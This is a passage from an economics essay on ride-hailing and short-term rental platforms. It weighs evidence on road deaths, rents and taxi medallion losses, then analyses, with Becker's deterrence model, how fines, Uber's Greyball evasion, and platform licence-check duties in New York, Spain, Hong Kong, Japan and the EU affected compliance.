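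*Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation* (Hall 2026), a review by a University of Alabama economist (not the Uber economist of the same name), still gives the Cohen figure for the United States and cites a recent study that put Chinese riders' surplus at $13.25 billion in 2024. Riders clearly gained, but estimates of the gain range from a few cents to more than $1.50 per dollar spent. Little of this gain can have come from the lack of licences, since by 2015 Uber's New York drivers held city licences and California had licensed the company. It came mostly from the app and from having more cars available.

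Airbnb's guests gained too. Farronato and Fradkin found in a 2022 paper on Airbnb and hotels that travellers benefited most in cities and on nights when hotels were full.

Using the Egyptian experiment, Christensen and colleagues calculated that much cheaper ride-hailing could bring users benefits worth 6.1 percent of Egypt's GDP and add external costs, such as congestion, worth 0.7 percent. The benefits would go to the most affluent, while everyone would share the costs.

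### Road deaths

Ride-hailing could save lives by giving people who have been drinking an easy way home. But it could also cause deaths because it puts more cars on the road. Drivers spend up to half their time without a passenger, and some passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a bus.

*The Cost of Convenience* (Barrios, Hochberg and Yi, 2020) compared the change in fatal crashes after Uber or Lyft arrived in an American city with the change in cities the companies had not yet reached, allowing for each city's existing trend. Deaths rose by about 3 percent, among pedestrians and cyclists as well as people in cars. Miles driven, traffic delays and new car registrations also rose, and deaths from drunk driving didn't fall. The paper estimates the cost of the lost lives at between $5.33 billion and $13.24 billion a year.

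Their data run to the end of 2016 and don't identify which crashes involved a ride-hailing car. Smartphones spread over the same years and distract drivers in general, so the researchers adjusted for local phone-industry activity and Google searches about phones. The increase remained, though these are rough measures of how many people were looking at a phone while driving.

Anderson and Davis think the main problem is using Uber's arrival date to measure its presence. By that measure, a city counts as having Uber whether ten people use it or ten thousand, and they found that arrival explained less than 3 percent of the variation in ride-hailing use between neighbourhoods and over time. When they repeated the usual analysis with arrival dates, the estimates were sometimes positive, sometimes negative and never statistically significant.

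They then obtained from Uber an index of monthly trips in each neighbourhood of about 4,000 people, from mid-2012 to the start of 2017. Alcohol-related road deaths fell where ride-hailing grew more. They estimated that, at 2019 levels of use, Uber cut such deaths by 6.1 percent, or 214 lives a year, and all road deaths by 4.0 percent, or 494 lives. Daytime deaths, which drunk driving affects less, didn't change. Before Uber existed, the trend in drunk-driving deaths was no different in neighbourhoods that later took to it. Marginal Revolution's *Uber and Traffic Fatalities* (2023) reprints the summary of a later version, which puts the fall at 5.4 percent of all road deaths in the areas where Uber operates and its value at $6.8 billion a year.

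If this is right, ride-hailing also benefited people who didn't use it, because drunk drivers kill pedestrians and people in other cars. Anderson and Davis attribute about half the value of the saved lives to such people, or to riders who hadn't fully considered their own safety. Their measure of ride-hailing is much better than the date the service arrived, but Uber's staff had the final say on which data to release. The daytime comparison also can't rule out that something else, such as more local policing, made the same neighbourhoods safer at night.

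Reviews of the wider research give reason for caution about both results. Morrison, Kirk and colleagues (2022), in *Ride-Hailing and Road Traffic Crashes*, found that studies with similar data and methods reached conflicting results on total crashes. The evidence on drunk driving was mostly favourable, though some studies found no effect. Two studies found more crashes involving pedestrians. They expect the effect to differ between places, since a city with good night buses has fewer drunk drivers for Uber to replace.

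Vancouver is an unusual test because regulators kept ride-hailing out by enforcing an existing rule. When Uber planned to launch there in 2012, British Columbia's transport board classed it as a limousine company, which had to charge at least $75 a trip. Apart from some small illegal services, the city had no ride-hailing until January 2020. *VancUber* (Cairncross, Hall and Palsson, 2025) compared Vancouver with a weighted mix of other cities that had followed the same path before Uber arrived. Its data were consistent with effects on road deaths ranging from a 31 percent fall to a 199 percent rise, which is far too wide a range to settle whether the true figure is nearer a 3 percent rise or a 5 percent fall.

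Cairncross and colleagues also pooled the results of 56 articles on ride-hailing's effects. The average effects on deaths, traffic congestion and use of public transport were all close to zero and not statistically significant. Estimates for individual cities varied widely. In Hall's review, effects on travel times ranged from a fall of 4.5 percent to a rise of 29 percent. An average near zero could hide harm in some cities and benefit in others.

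The drop in drunk driving seems the better supported of the two effects, but nobody has established whether ride-hailing raised or lowered road deaths overall. If it did raise them, the missing licence is probably not the main reason. Barrios and colleagues mostly blame extra traffic, which licensed drivers cause too. They also found that deaths rose even after adjusting for miles driven, which they took as a sign that the new drivers might be worse. But in phone data from Chicago, New Jersey and Houston, licensed and unlicensed drivers showed no consistent difference in driving.

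A licence matters more for who pays after a crash. Anderson and Davis note that in 2021 only Maine required ordinary drivers to carry more than $30,000 of cover for each person they injure, while the federal government values a life at $10.9 million. California required $1 million of cover per incident for ride-hailing trips, far more than the law required for private cars. None of these studies counted the people who went uncompensated because a driver lacked cover, so there is least evidence about the harm that most clearly follows from a missing licence.

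### Rents and house prices

When a landlord switches a flat from yearly tenants to tourists, residents have one fewer home to rent. This should raise rents, but it is hard to measure by how much, because lively neighbourhoods attract both tourists and better-paid residents, who can also push up rents.

Barron, Kung and Proserpio estimated Airbnb's effect on housing costs across the United States in *The Effect of Home-Sharing on House Prices and Rents* (2021). They predicted the growth of listings in each postal area from the growth of Google searches for Airbnb and how touristy the area was before Airbnb became popular. Touristy areas should have gained listings faster as more people heard of the site, whatever was happening to local rents. In a typical area, a 1 percent increase in listings raised rents by 0.018 percent and house prices by 0.026 percent.

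These numbers are small, but listings grew quickly. If the same relationship holds for larger changes, doubling the listings would raise rents by about 1.3 percent, or about $25 a month on a $2,000 flat. Rents rose more where fewer people owned the home they lived in, as one would expect if landlords were switching from long lets to short ones. The total number of homes didn't change, but fewer were available for long lets.

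The evidence that Airbnb raised rents is fairly convincing, because the number of long lets also fell, which would push rents up. The size of the effect is less certain. Touristy neighbourhoods may have become more fashionable over the same years for reasons unrelated to Airbnb, and some of the resulting rent increase would then be wrongly attributed to Airbnb. It also doesn't follow that rents will fall when a city removes short lets. Rents in New York kept rising after its crackdown in 2023.

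Landlords and homeowners gain part of what tenants lose, since landlords collect the higher rents and homeowners can sell for more. That is little comfort to a tenant who pays an extra $25 a month and didn't agree to the increase when a neighbour's flat went on Airbnb.

A licence that any host can get doesn't put a flat back on the long-let market. Paperwork alone may discourage some hosts, as when Chicago's listings fell after it introduced registration and a new tax, but the pressure on rents depends on how many homes hosts let to tourists and for how many nights. New York's thirty-day rule in effect limited these lets, and Airbnb hosts who broke it were causing the harm that a limit can prevent. In San Francisco the limit on days affected rents more than the registration number did. Fire safety is different, because inspecting fire exits could make a short let safer without reducing the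 number of short lets.

### Taxi owners and their loans

Among people who neither rode with nor drove for the apps, owners of taxi medallions lost the most. *Regulatory Distortion* (Anil and Ellison, 2022) compiles medallion prices from several large American cities. Prices levelled off soon after Uber arrived and then collapsed, often after the number of sales had dropped. By 2022 ride-hailing had more than 90 percent of New York's market.

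The same sequence occurred in several cities, so ride-hailing was very likely a major cause. The old shortage of taxis could make licences very valuable. At the start of 2012, Vancouver had 9.4 taxis for every 10,000 people, compared with 18 in Toronto and 27 in Montreal. Vancouver charged 522 Canadian dollars for a taxi licence, but according to Cairncross and colleagues, the right to use one sold for 800,000 dollars.

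In New York, though, medallion prices had also risen further than taxi earnings could justify. A 2019 New York Times investigation by Brian Rosenthal found that medallions had gone from $200,000 in 2002 to more than $1 million in 2014, while drivers' incomes barely changed. Lenders had encouraged drivers, many of them immigrants, to take out loans they had little hope of repaying, and the city had promoted medallions as an investment. By 2019, more than 950 owners had filed for bankruptcy. Some of the fall in prices would probably have happened without Uber, but Uber made a recovery much less likely. In 2021, after drivers went on hunger strike, the city agreed with the largest lender to cut many of the loans to $170,000 and guarantee them.

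These losses can be roughly compared with riders' gains. If each of New York's 13,437 medallions lost $800,000, the total loss was about $10.7 billion, equivalent to some $540 million a year at 5 percent interest. On Cohen and colleagues' estimate, riders in four cities gained more than five times that annual amount in 2015. At 14 cents of surplus per dollar spent, the same riders gained about $260 million, or roughly half the annual loss. Ride-hailing grew a great deal after 2015, which shifts the comparison back in riders' favor, but the result still depends on which estimate of their surplus is used.

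Many economists would not treat medallion owners' losses as the same kind of harm as a road death. Passengers had borne the burden of scarce cabs through long waits and regulated fares. When medallion prices fell, much of what owners lost went to passengers and new drivers. That is a reason both to welcome the change and to compensate people who had borrowed to buy medallions, at prices the city had encouraged, before they lost most of their value.

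Medallion prices in New York collapsed because the city put no limit on the number of Uber cars until 2018. Those cars were licensed, so a lack of licensing had little to do with the collapse. Any licence open to all qualified drivers would have had much the same effect on medallion owners.

Anil and Ellison found a similar pattern in Uber's choice of cities. They scored the 2015 taxi rules of 250 American cities on safety, daily operations and barriers to entry, and compared the scores with Uber's arrival dates. After adjusting for population, wages and public transport, they estimated that at any given time Uber was three times as likely to enter a city with the highest barriers as one with the lowest. Strict safety rules made no difference. The result for barriers was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis, and the scores cover only the 2015 rules.

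This suggests that Uber gained more from the shortage of taxis than from escaping background checks, which favours Kalanick's account over Edelman's. But Anil and Ellison's safety score covers fingerprints, background checks, medical certificates, drivers' ages and hours, and the age of cars. It leaves out insurance, the cost Edelman most sharply accused Uber of passing on to others.

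## When a fine costs less than complying

Edelman's remedy of enforcing the existing rules against everyone fails if companies can treat fines as a business expense, as Uber did when it paid its drivers' fines in Miami. For enforcement to work, fines must be large and likely enough that obeying the rules is cheaper.

### Becker's condition

The economist Gary Becker assumed in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that people break a law when they expect to do better that way than by obeying it. In his Nobel lecture he recalled being late for a student's oral exam at Columbia University and choosing between a car park and an illegal space on the street. He compared the price of the car park with the size of a ticket and the chance of getting one, then parked on the street and did not get a ticket.

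In its simplest form, breaking a rule pays when

G > p × F

Here G is what a company gains by breaking the rule instead of obeying it, including the costs it avoids and the profit on sales the rule would have prevented. F is the size of the penalty, and p is the chance that the company pays it. Before the company pays, somebody has to notice the breach, the authorities have to prove it, and the penalty has to survive any appeal. The expected penalty is p times F.

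The firm in the earlier example saves $2 on each of 500 rides a day by dropping its licence, or $365,000 a year. If the city catches such firms one year in ten, the fine has to be more than $3.65 million to wipe out the saving. Even a $1 million fine would leave the firm about $265,000 a year ahead on average.

Becker's full version also allows for attitudes to risk. Doubling the chance of a fine raises the expected penalty as much as doubling its size, but he showed that people who like taking risks respond more to the chance. The investors behind a start-up are in a similar position. They lose only what they put in if an enormous fine bankrupts the company, and they own part of a very large business if the fine never comes.

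Officials can also take away a permission, and a company may care about that more than about the money. Adding this to the condition, breaking the rule pays when

G > p × F + q × L

where L is the profit a company expects to earn with a permission it holds or hopes to get, and q is the chance that the breach costs it that permission. Suppose the firm in the example also runs a licensed airport shuttle worth $4 million to its owners. A one-in-ten yearly chance of losing the shuttle costs them $400,000 on average, which is more than the $365,000 saving, before any fine at all. A firm with no licence of any kind, and no hope of one, has nothing to lose here. The threat that works best on licensed firms may therefore do nothing to an unlicensed one.

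Becker thought the expected penalty should reflect the harm an offence does to others, so that somebody whose gain exceeds the harm can break the rule and pay for it. In the earlier example, such a penalty would make it worthwhile for the firm to drop its licence if the requirements had prevented 50 cents of harm a ride, but not if they had prevented $3. So a company that pays its fines and carries on may be paying for the harm it causes. But this defence works only if somebody has estimated the harm and the company pays often enough to cover it, and no city seems to have set its ride-hailing fines that way.

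### Who paid Uber's fines

Uber's drivers were the first to be penalized, because police could stop their cars but not the app. In France, police fined people who drove for UberPop, Uber's service with unlicensed drivers, and Uber paid the fines for them, as it did in many other places. A part-time driver would probably give up after one $1,000 ticket. Uber would lose much more than that if its drivers started giving up, and the ticket costs it only 10 cents a driver when spread over a fleet of 10,000. Because Uber paid, the fines fell on its investors, who weren't troubled by them, instead of deterring drivers.

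Pennsylvania fined Uber itself. Two administrative judges set the $49 million penalty that Edelman cited, but the state's Public Utility Commission cut it to $11.4 million in April 2016. The fine was for about 123,000 trips that Uber had arranged without permission in 2014. Investors valued Uber at more than $60 billion when the fine was cut. Uber lost nearly $3 billion in 2016, so the fine equalled less than a day and a half of losses.

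The fine looks trivial next to the size of the company, but it was heavy by Becker's condition, which compares the penalty with the gain from the breach. It came to about $93 a trip. If Uber kept $3 from a typical fare (an assumed figure), the trips would have been worth running only if it put the chance of such a fine below about 3 percent.

Uber may well have thought the chance was that low in 2014, when most cities were sending letters and ticketing drivers. The $3 also understates what Uber stood to gain. It was losing money to win passengers and drivers who would use the app for years, and an early trip in a new city could be worth far more than Uber's share of one fare. Uber also kept its permission to operate, a two-year experimental licence that the commission had given it before settling on the fine.

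In January 2016, California's commission found Uber's subsidiary in contempt for withholding data about its rides, fined the company $7.6 million, and threatened to suspend its permit if it didn't pay within 30 days. Uber said it would pay and appeal. The fine was smaller than Pennsylvania's, but a suspension would have closed Uber's private-car service in its home state.

### Greyball and the chance of being caught

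A company can also lower p, the chance of being caught. Uber's Greyball program made it hard for inspectors to book a ride, which they usually have to do to prove that an unlicensed driver is working. To find accounts that might belong to inspectors, Uber's staff drew a digital boundary around government offices and noted who kept opening and closing the app there. They also checked whether a user's credit card came from an institution such as a police credit union, and looked people up on social media. The app then showed the people they had tagged cars that didn't exist, or no cars at all.

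Uber opened in Portland, Oregon, without permission in December 2014. The city later investigated and found that Uber had tagged 17 accounts there, 16 of them belonging to officials, and had refused 29 ride requests from those accounts within two weeks. The refusals were few for a company arranging thousands of trips, but the method was effective because a city might have only a handful of inspectors, and hiding from them could remove most of the risk of being caught.

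Uber said at first that it used the program against people who broke its terms of service, including opponents who worked with officials on stings to entrap drivers. Taxi drivers did attack some Uber drivers, and the program could also screen out attackers. But given how Uber chose whom to tag, it must have targeted officials deliberately.

Suppose a company gains $1 million from a breach that carries a $5 million fine. If it has a one-in-four chance of paying, the expected penalty, in Becker's terms, is $1.25 million, so obeying is cheaper. If hiding from inspectors cuts that chance to one in twenty, the expected penalty falls to $250,000, and the fine would have to exceed $20 million to make obeying cheaper again. A separate penalty for hiding would be simpler, provided it was large.

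### Penalties that did change conduct

Some penalties did lead companies to comply. In September 2014 a Frankfurt court ordered Uber to stop offering UberPop in Germany or face a fine of up to €250,000 per trip. Uber said it would continue, and two weeks later the court lifted the order because it no longer considered the matter urgent. In March 2015, after a full hearing, the court banned the service nationwide under threat of the same fine. Within months Uber had replaced UberPop in Germany with a service that used licensed drivers. A fine per trip grows with the number of trips, so a company can't treat it as a one-off cost of entering the market. Taxi Deutschland, the taxi co-operative that brought the case, also had members on the streets every day who had an incentive to report breaches.

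In France, a 2014 law made organising a service like UberPop an offence punishable by up to two years in prison. UberPop kept running through many months of tickets, but the company suspended it within a week of the police taking two of its managers into custody in June 2015. A court fined the company €800,000 a year later, with half of the fine suspended. The arrests may not have been the only reason Uber stopped the service, since taxi drivers had also been blocking roads and attacking Uber cars that June, and Uber said it was acting to protect its drivers. Still, managers have more reason to fear prison than a fine, because investors can pay the fine for them.

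Platforms also keep records that can make proof almost certain once officials obtain them. Uber paid its Danish drivers through the Netherlands, and Dutch tax officials passed the payment records to Denmark. Prosecutors used the records to charge drivers, and in 2018 the Danish Supreme Court upheld fines on four drivers, the largest of which was 486,500 kroner, or more than $70,000. Uber had left Denmark the year before because of a new taxi law, so nobody can tell whether fines this large would have made all its drivers quit.

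Airbnb gave way quickly over San Francisco's 2016 law on booking fees, probably in part because its own accounts would have listed every offence.

### Spain's fine on Airbnb

Spain's consumer ministry has tried to tie the size of a fine to the profit made from breaking the rules. In December 2025 it fined Airbnb €64,055,311 over 65,122 listings. Some had no licence, some showed a number that didn't match the official registers, and some did not truthfully state whether the host was a business or a private person. According to La Voz de Lanzarote's *Fine of 64 million to Airbnb for advertising unlicensed vacation rentals* (2025), the fine was six times the illicit profit Airbnb had made on them.

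Dividing the €64 million fine by six gives a profit of about €10.7 million, or €164 a listing, against a fine of about €984 a listing. A company facing those figures can expect to profit from breaking the rule as long as it puts the chance of the fine below one in six. Six is also the highest multiple the ministry can apply. A notice about large holiday-let landlords from the same ministry, the Ministerio de Derechos Sociales, Consumo y Agenda 2030 (2026), gives the penalty for a serious breach as up to €100,000, or above that, four to six times the illicit gain. At four times, the chance of a fine has to reach one in four to remove the expected profit. If Spanish officials catch fewer than one in six offenders, they can't make up for it with a larger multiple.

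The ministry also counted only the profit Airbnb made between the ministry's warning and the removal of the listings, leaving out anything it had earned from the same homes earlier. The Irish Times' *Spain fines Airbnb €64m for listing unlicensed properties on platform* dates the warning to 2024 and the removal to July 2025, so the count covers at least six months. If the listings had made money at the same rate for six times the counted period, the fine would have equalled the total profit, and Airbnb could have expected to profit from breaking the rule unless the fine was certain.

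A delayed fine also costs a company less, because it can use the money until it has to pay. The table shows how likely the fine has to be before complying is cheaper, assuming the money earns 10 percent a year.

| Profit counted | When Airbnb pays | Chance needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| From the warning only (€10.7 million) | At once | 17 percent |
| From the warning only (€10.7 million) | After four years | 24 percent |
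| Twice as much (€21.4 million) | At once | 33 percent |
| Twice as much (€21.4 million) | After four years | 49 percent |

On 23 March 2026, the Madrid High Court refused to suspend payment of Airbnb's €64 million fine during its appeal, so the company has to pay before the final judgment, according to Thykjaer's *Spanish court orders Airbnb to pay €64 million fine* (2026). The judges did not rule on whether the fine was lawful, and Airbnb said it would keep contesting it. Ara's *The court orders Airbnb to pay a $64 million fine* reports that Airbnb could ask the same court to reconsider the refusal, and that the court had let several low-cost airlines postpone paying fines from the same ministry. A company that broke Spanish consumer law therefore could not have known beforehand whether it would have to pay promptly.

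Airbnb argues that platforms had no duty to display registration numbers until 1 July 2025, as El Cronista reports. This is a serious argument, because the listings came down that same month, and if the court accepts it, much of the period behind the fine would fall before the duty began. The ministry relied on general consumer law, under which an advertisement for an unlicensed flat can mislead a customer whether or not the platform has to show a number. The Madrid court had twice supported the ministry's orders to remove listings, including one covering 34,728 of them, which suggests some sympathy for that reading. But ordering a platform to remove advertisements is easier to justify than fining it €64 million for having carried them.

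Two smaller parts of the penalty are harder to defend as deterrents. The ministry fined Airbnb €10,000 for not answering its requests for information during the investigation, and €55,000 for breaching provisional orders. The breach cost Airbnb more than €55,000, because each extra week online also raised the profit that the ministry multiplied by six to set the main fine. But refusing information can prevent the main fine altogether. On these figures, a company would gain by staying silent if silence cut its chance of a €64 million fine by more than about one in 6,400.

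Airbnb took down the 65,000 listings five months before it was fined, after the courts had upheld orders from the Ministry of Social Rights, Consumer Affairs and Agenda 2030. The ministry announced the removal in August 2025 in *Consumer Affairs secures removal of 65,000 illegal Airbnb listings*. It said there that its analysts had found another 54,728 active listings without the registration number that the law had required since 1 July, and that it had passed the list to Airbnb so that the company could remove or correct them.

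Those listings aren't evidence that the fine failed, because the ministry found them before imposing it. A missing number also doesn't prove a missing licence, and the rule was only a month old. But the listings do show a weakness in removing the ones officials have identified, since new ones can appear while the authorities and the company argue about the old ones. New York's registration law avoids this problem by requiring platforms to check each booking in advance.

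### Hong Kong's new licence

Uber has operated in Hong Kong since 2014, and for most of those twelve years it faced little legal risk. The Legislative Council's *Report of the Bills Committee on Road Traffic (Amendment) (Ride-hailing Service) Bill* (2025) states that the city had no law regulating ride-hailing platforms. Uber's drivers could still commit an offence by carrying passengers for pay without a permit. *Hong Kong proposes issuing 10,000 permits for drivers on ride-hailing apps* (Leung, 2026) reports that police arrested some of them and that courts fined more than two dozen in 2018. Uber says more than 30,000 drivers were active there over a recent year.

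The city passed a licensing law in October 2025. Most of its provisions took effect on 3 August 2026, and the rest follow on 22 August 2027, according to the government's announcement, *Ride-hailing webpage set to launch* (2026). By then every platform will need a licence, and every car and driver on it will need a permit. A platform licence lasts up to five years and costs HK$1.2 million (about US$154,000) a year. Under the terms the government set in *Ride-hailing licence applications open* (2026), applicants need HK$50 million in paid-up capital, at least HK$30 million each in bank deposits and credit facilities, and a record of handling 100,000 orders a day in at least two cities.

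A platform that operates without a licence faces a fine of up to HK$1 million and 12 months' imprisonment, according to The Star's *What Hong Kong’s planned ride-hailing regime could mean*. One year's licence fee is more than the maximum fine. Leaving aside the prison term, an unlicensed platform convicted and fined the maximum every year for five years would pay HK$5 million, while a licensed one would pay HK$6 million in fees.

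The fee is probably the smaller part of the cost of complying. Hong Kong will permit only 10,000 ride-hailing cars, and only the registered owner may drive each one. The government estimates that ride-hailing provides about 114,000 trips a day. That is fewer than four trips each for 30,000 drivers, but more than eleven each for 10,000 cars. Full-time drivers could make that many, and the platforms can offer taxis too, but many of today's drivers work part-time. Uber warned that even with 15,000 permits, waits might double at some times and fares could rise by as much as 70 percent. Uber has an interest in a higher cap, so its forecast is an upper bound at best. If the platforms lost a quarter of their trips because of the cap, and would have kept HK$20 from each (both assumed figures), they would together lose HK$570,000 a day, which would exceed the maximum fine within two days.

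The law treats licensed platforms more severely than unlicensed ones in one respect. A licensed platform can be fined up to HK$10,000 for each unpermitted car or driver it allows onto its system on a first conviction, and up to HK$25,000 on later ones. With more than 100 such drivers, its maximum fine exceeds that of an unlicensed platform. With 20,000, it could reach HK$200 million. A company that considered only the fines would do better to operate without a licence.

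Yet Uber announced on 29 October 2026 that it had applied for a licence, and said it fully supported a "clear and formal regime" (*Uber Submits Application for Ride-hailing Service Licence*, press release carried by LiveNews.co.nz, 2026). The government received eight applications, more than it had expected. On 29 November the transport secretary, Mable Chan, said the government hoped to issue the first licences by December, and that licensed platforms should start operating in the first half of 2027 (森焱, *香港網約車首批平台牌照 爭取 11 月底至 12 月發出*, 2026). The government had not yet named the successful companies.

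The threat of prison is one likely reason for a platform to get a licence. The fine for operating without one is small, but somebody can go to jail, and Uber has managers in the city. A licence strengthens this threat, because a licensed company has to keep executives and an office in Hong Kong. Another likely reason is that a licensed platform can advertise, recruit drivers and sign up taxis without worrying about a raid. If it stays unlicensed, its licensed competitors will still be able to do these things. Once it has a licence, it also has something to lose, because the Transport Department can suspend or cancel the licence for breaches. On this reading, the HK$1 million fine hardly affects the decision.

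Hong Kong could support Kang's view, since the city wrote rules for ride-hailing after the service had operated outside the law for a decade. But those rules cap the service at just over half the size of the city's fleet of 18,000 taxis. The cap followed years of pressure from taxi companies, which is consistent with Koopman and colleagues' argument.

Unlike the platforms, most drivers can't both obey the law and keep the work. Applications for driver permits opened on 30 November, and the government will grant one to everyone who qualifies. It will invite applications for vehicle permits in early 2027 and hold a lottery if more than 10,000 people apply, according to its notice *網約車駕駛許可證下周起接受申請* (2026). By late November, about 9,000 of the some 15,000 people who had sat the written test had passed. Someone can therefore pass the test, take the course, get a driver permit and still miss out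 on a vehicle permit in the lottery. Uber estimates that more than 20,000 people will lose the chance to earn. Each of them can stop, become a taxi driver or carry on illegally.

Against drivers who carry on without a ride-hailing permit, the new law relies much more on the threat of losing their ordinary driving licence than on fines. A first offence carries a fine of up to HK$10,000 and up to six months in prison. But courts must now normally ban a convicted driver from driving for one to three years, whereas before they could set any length of ban or none, and the authorities can impound the car for six months.

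Suppose a part-time driver clears HK$6,000 a month, or HK$72,000 a year. If the fine were the only penalty, he would come out HK$62,000 ahead even if the police caught him every year. A one-year ban would cost him another HK$72,000 in lost earnings, and six months without a car would cost HK$30,000 in taxis and buses, at HK$5,000 a month. Together with the fine, these bring the total cost of being caught to HK$112,000. Carrying on would still be profitable unless he thinks the chance of being caught in a year is above 64 percent. These figures are invented, and they leave out prison and the stigma of a conviction. A ban would cost someone who drives a delivery van by day far more than his evening fares, so a much lower chance of being caught would be enough to stop him.

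Ride-hailing drivers in Hong Kong have had a very low chance of being fined. Courts fined about two dozen in 2018, which would have been fewer than one in a hundred even if the city had had only 3,000 drivers then, a tenth of today's number. One reason was that police could prove that a car had carried paying passengers but not who was driving it. They could order the owner to name the driver, but some owners refused, and prosecutors then had no one to charge. Under the new law, if 60 days after serving the order police still have reasonable cause to believe that they can't identify the driver, they can start a procedure to suspend the vehicle's licence and hold the car for six months.

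This makes violations easier to prove but not to detect, because an officer still has to spot the car. Licensed platforms will have to give the Transport Department operating data and check, by face recognition for example, that the person driving is the owner. But drivers who move to an unlicensed app or a chat group will be as hard to find as before. The Standard (2026) reports that Mark Chong, a lawmaker, said in August that past enforcement had not been enough to deter drivers and that whether they leave will depend on the government's determination. The first test will come when up to 20,000 drivers learn that they have not won a permit.

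## What has removed unlicensed providers from the market

Hong Kong's police had to spot an unlicensed car before they could act against its driver. Other governments have made the platforms responsible for checking licences. The platforms already know who is driving or hosting, and they handle the customer's money. The effect is fairly easy to measure for short-term rentals, because anyone can count the listings on a public website before and after a rule takes effect.

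### New York's check on every booking

New York State banned most lets of under 30 days in 2010, with little effect. New York City's Local Law 18, adopted in January 2022 and enforced from 5 September 2023, left the ban almost unchanged. For a short let, the host must still live in the home, stay there during the visit and take no more than two guests. The law added a platform duty, meaning a legal duty on the platform itself to refuse unlicensed drivers, listings or services. Hosts must register with the mayor's Office of Special Enforcement. Before a platform takes a fee for a booking, it must send the listing's details to the city's system, and it may not process the booking unless the system finds a matching registration.

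The city can fine a platform up to $1,500 or three times its fees, whichever is greater, for each booking it processes without a match. If Airbnb earned $90 from a typical stay (an assumed figure), breaking the rule would be profitable only if it expected a fine on fewer than 6 percent of these bookings. The real chance would be much higher, since officials can compare a platform's records with their own register without visiting homes.

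Inside Airbnb, a campaigning project that collects data from the company's site, counted about 22,000 short-stay listings in the city in early August 2023 and fewer than 7,000 on the day enforcement began. Over the same month, Airbnb gained about 11,000 listings with a 30-night minimum stay, which need no registration. Many of these were probably the same flats under new terms, which would mean that far more homes left the short-stay market than left Airbnb.

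By the start of enforcement, the office had received about 3,800 applications and approved fewer than 300, so some hosts who qualified also had to stop letting while they waited. Airbnb called the rules a de facto ban and sued in June 2023, but a judge dismissed the case that August.

### Where the guests went, and what happened to rents

Some New York hosts moved to Craigslist and Facebook groups, which take no booking fee and so have nothing to check. Guests who pay a host directly lose the platform's refunds and insurance, so hosts who carried on illegally became riskier to deal with. Other travellers stayed across the river. Demand in Jersey City and nearby New Jersey towns was up by roughly half that autumn from a year earlier, according to AirDNA, which sells data on short lets.

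New York's hotels also gained. Their rates rose by about 7 percent in the year to July 2024, compared with about 2 percent nationally, according to CoStar data that Airbnb publicised. Airbnb blamed the law, but the city was also renting more than a hundred hotels to house newly arrived migrants, and since 2021 it had required a special permit for any new hotel. Each of these would have raised prices on its own, and nobody has convincingly separated their effects.

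Tenants saw no obvious benefit because too few homes were involved. Even if all 15,000 or so short lets that disappeared had been whole flats and had gone to yearly tenants, they would have added only about 0.7 percent to the city's roughly 2.3 million rental homes. Rents in New York can move by several percent a year for other reasons, which would hide the effect of so small an increase. Effects are easier to detect where researchers can compare similar places. Koster, van Ommeren and Volkhausen's *Short-term rentals and the housing market* (2021) found that when some cities in Los Angeles County restricted short lets, listings there halved and rents and house prices fell by about 2 percent.

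### The same rule with and without the platforms

San Francisco comes closest to a controlled comparison, because it kept its registration rule and changed who had to enforce it. From February 2015, hosts had to register or risk a fine of $484 a day. More than a year later, only about a fifth had registered. The city couldn't easily find the others because Airbnb's listings didn't show exact addresses.

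Under its 2017 settlement with San Francisco, Airbnb passes hosts' applications to the city's short-term rental office and sends it a monthly list of the homes on the site. If the office tells Airbnb that a registration is invalid, Airbnb has to cancel the bookings and take down the listing. This agreement led to the January 2018 removals, which cut Airbnb's listings in the city by nearly half, much more than three years of threatening hosts with fines had achieved.

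Bibler and colleagues estimate that stays fell by less, under a third. Probably the listings that disappeared were less busy than those that remained, or the remaining hosts took some of the guests who would have stayed in them. Counting the listings removed therefore overstates how much illegal business a rule has stopped.

Japan made a similar change nationwide. Until 2018 many Japanese hosts let their homes without the permit that hotel law required. The Private Lodging Business Act, which took effect on 15 June 2018, gave them a simpler route, under which a host notifies the local government, receives a number and may let the home for up to 180 nights a year. Platforms must register with the national tourism agency and may not list a home that has no number. The maximum fine for operating illegally rose from ¥30,000 (about $270) to ¥1 million.

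Two weeks before the law took effect, the agency told platforms to cancel existing bookings at homes without a number. Airbnb's Japanese listings fell from about 62,000 to fewer than 14,000. Thousands of travellers lost their rooms at short notice, and Airbnb set up a $10 million fund to help them.

Airbnb's supply in Japan then recovered to about 50,000 homes by mid-2019, because hosts could get a registration number or, to let all year, a licence as a small inn. In New York, most of the hosts who disappeared could never have registered, because they were letting whole flats while living elsewhere. Hotel prices and rents in Japan are a poor guide, because developers were building hotels for the 2020 Olympics and tourist numbers were rising quickly.

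### The EU's lighter version

The EU's regulation on short-term rental data has applied since 20 May 2026. It was needed partly because the Court of Justice's 2019 ruling on Airbnb limited what any one country could require of platforms. The regulation doesn't limit rentals or require countries to register hosts, but a country or city that does register them must promptly issue each host a number through an online procedure. Platforms must let hosts display the number, check a random sample of numbers against the official register, and send the authorities a monthly report (quarterly for small platforms) on each home, including its address and how many nights guests stayed.

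Officials can use the reports to find a flat that exceeds a city's limit on nights, which inspectors could not do by watching the building. But random checks miss some invalid registration numbers. New York's system stops a booking before the guest pays, whereas the European system mostly relies on officials to notice a problem and order the listing's removal. Spain began requiring registration numbers ten months before the European rules applied, and a month later its analysts were still finding tens of thousands of listings without a number.

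Travellers booked more than 850 million nights in the EU through the largest platforms in 2024, so even a small error rate would leave many illegal stays. The regulation has applied for little more than six months, including a summer season, which is too short to fairly compare the number of listings before and after.

### Companies that left

Ride-hailing apps have no public page of listings to count, but in a few places the unlicensed service ended on a known date. Makó, Illéssy and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Platform Work in the Context of the Regulatory Loophole*, describe one such case in Hungary. Uber opened in Budapest in November 2014. Its drivers took none of the exams, aptitude tests or business courses required of taxi drivers, their cars needed no annual roadworthiness test, and Uber paid no deposit to the transport regulator.

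Taxi drivers blocked traffic in the capital in January 2016. Uber then began requiring driver training but still maintained that the old rules either didn't apply to it or imposed needless costs. The government refused to negotiate, saying that every company had to compete on equal terms whatever technology it used. That summer parliament passed a law that let the communications authority block the websites and apps of unlicensed dispatch services. Uber left on 13 July 2016.

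App-based rides remained available in Budapest. Taxify, an Estonian company now called Bolt, accepted the licensing conditions and became one of the city's fastest-growing taxi companies, according to Makó and colleagues. This supports Edelman's argument that enforcing the rules need not eliminate the technology. Passengers lost Uber's discount, however, because every taxi in the city must charge the same official fare. Uber returned in 2024 by working with Főtaxi, one of the city's established taxi firms.

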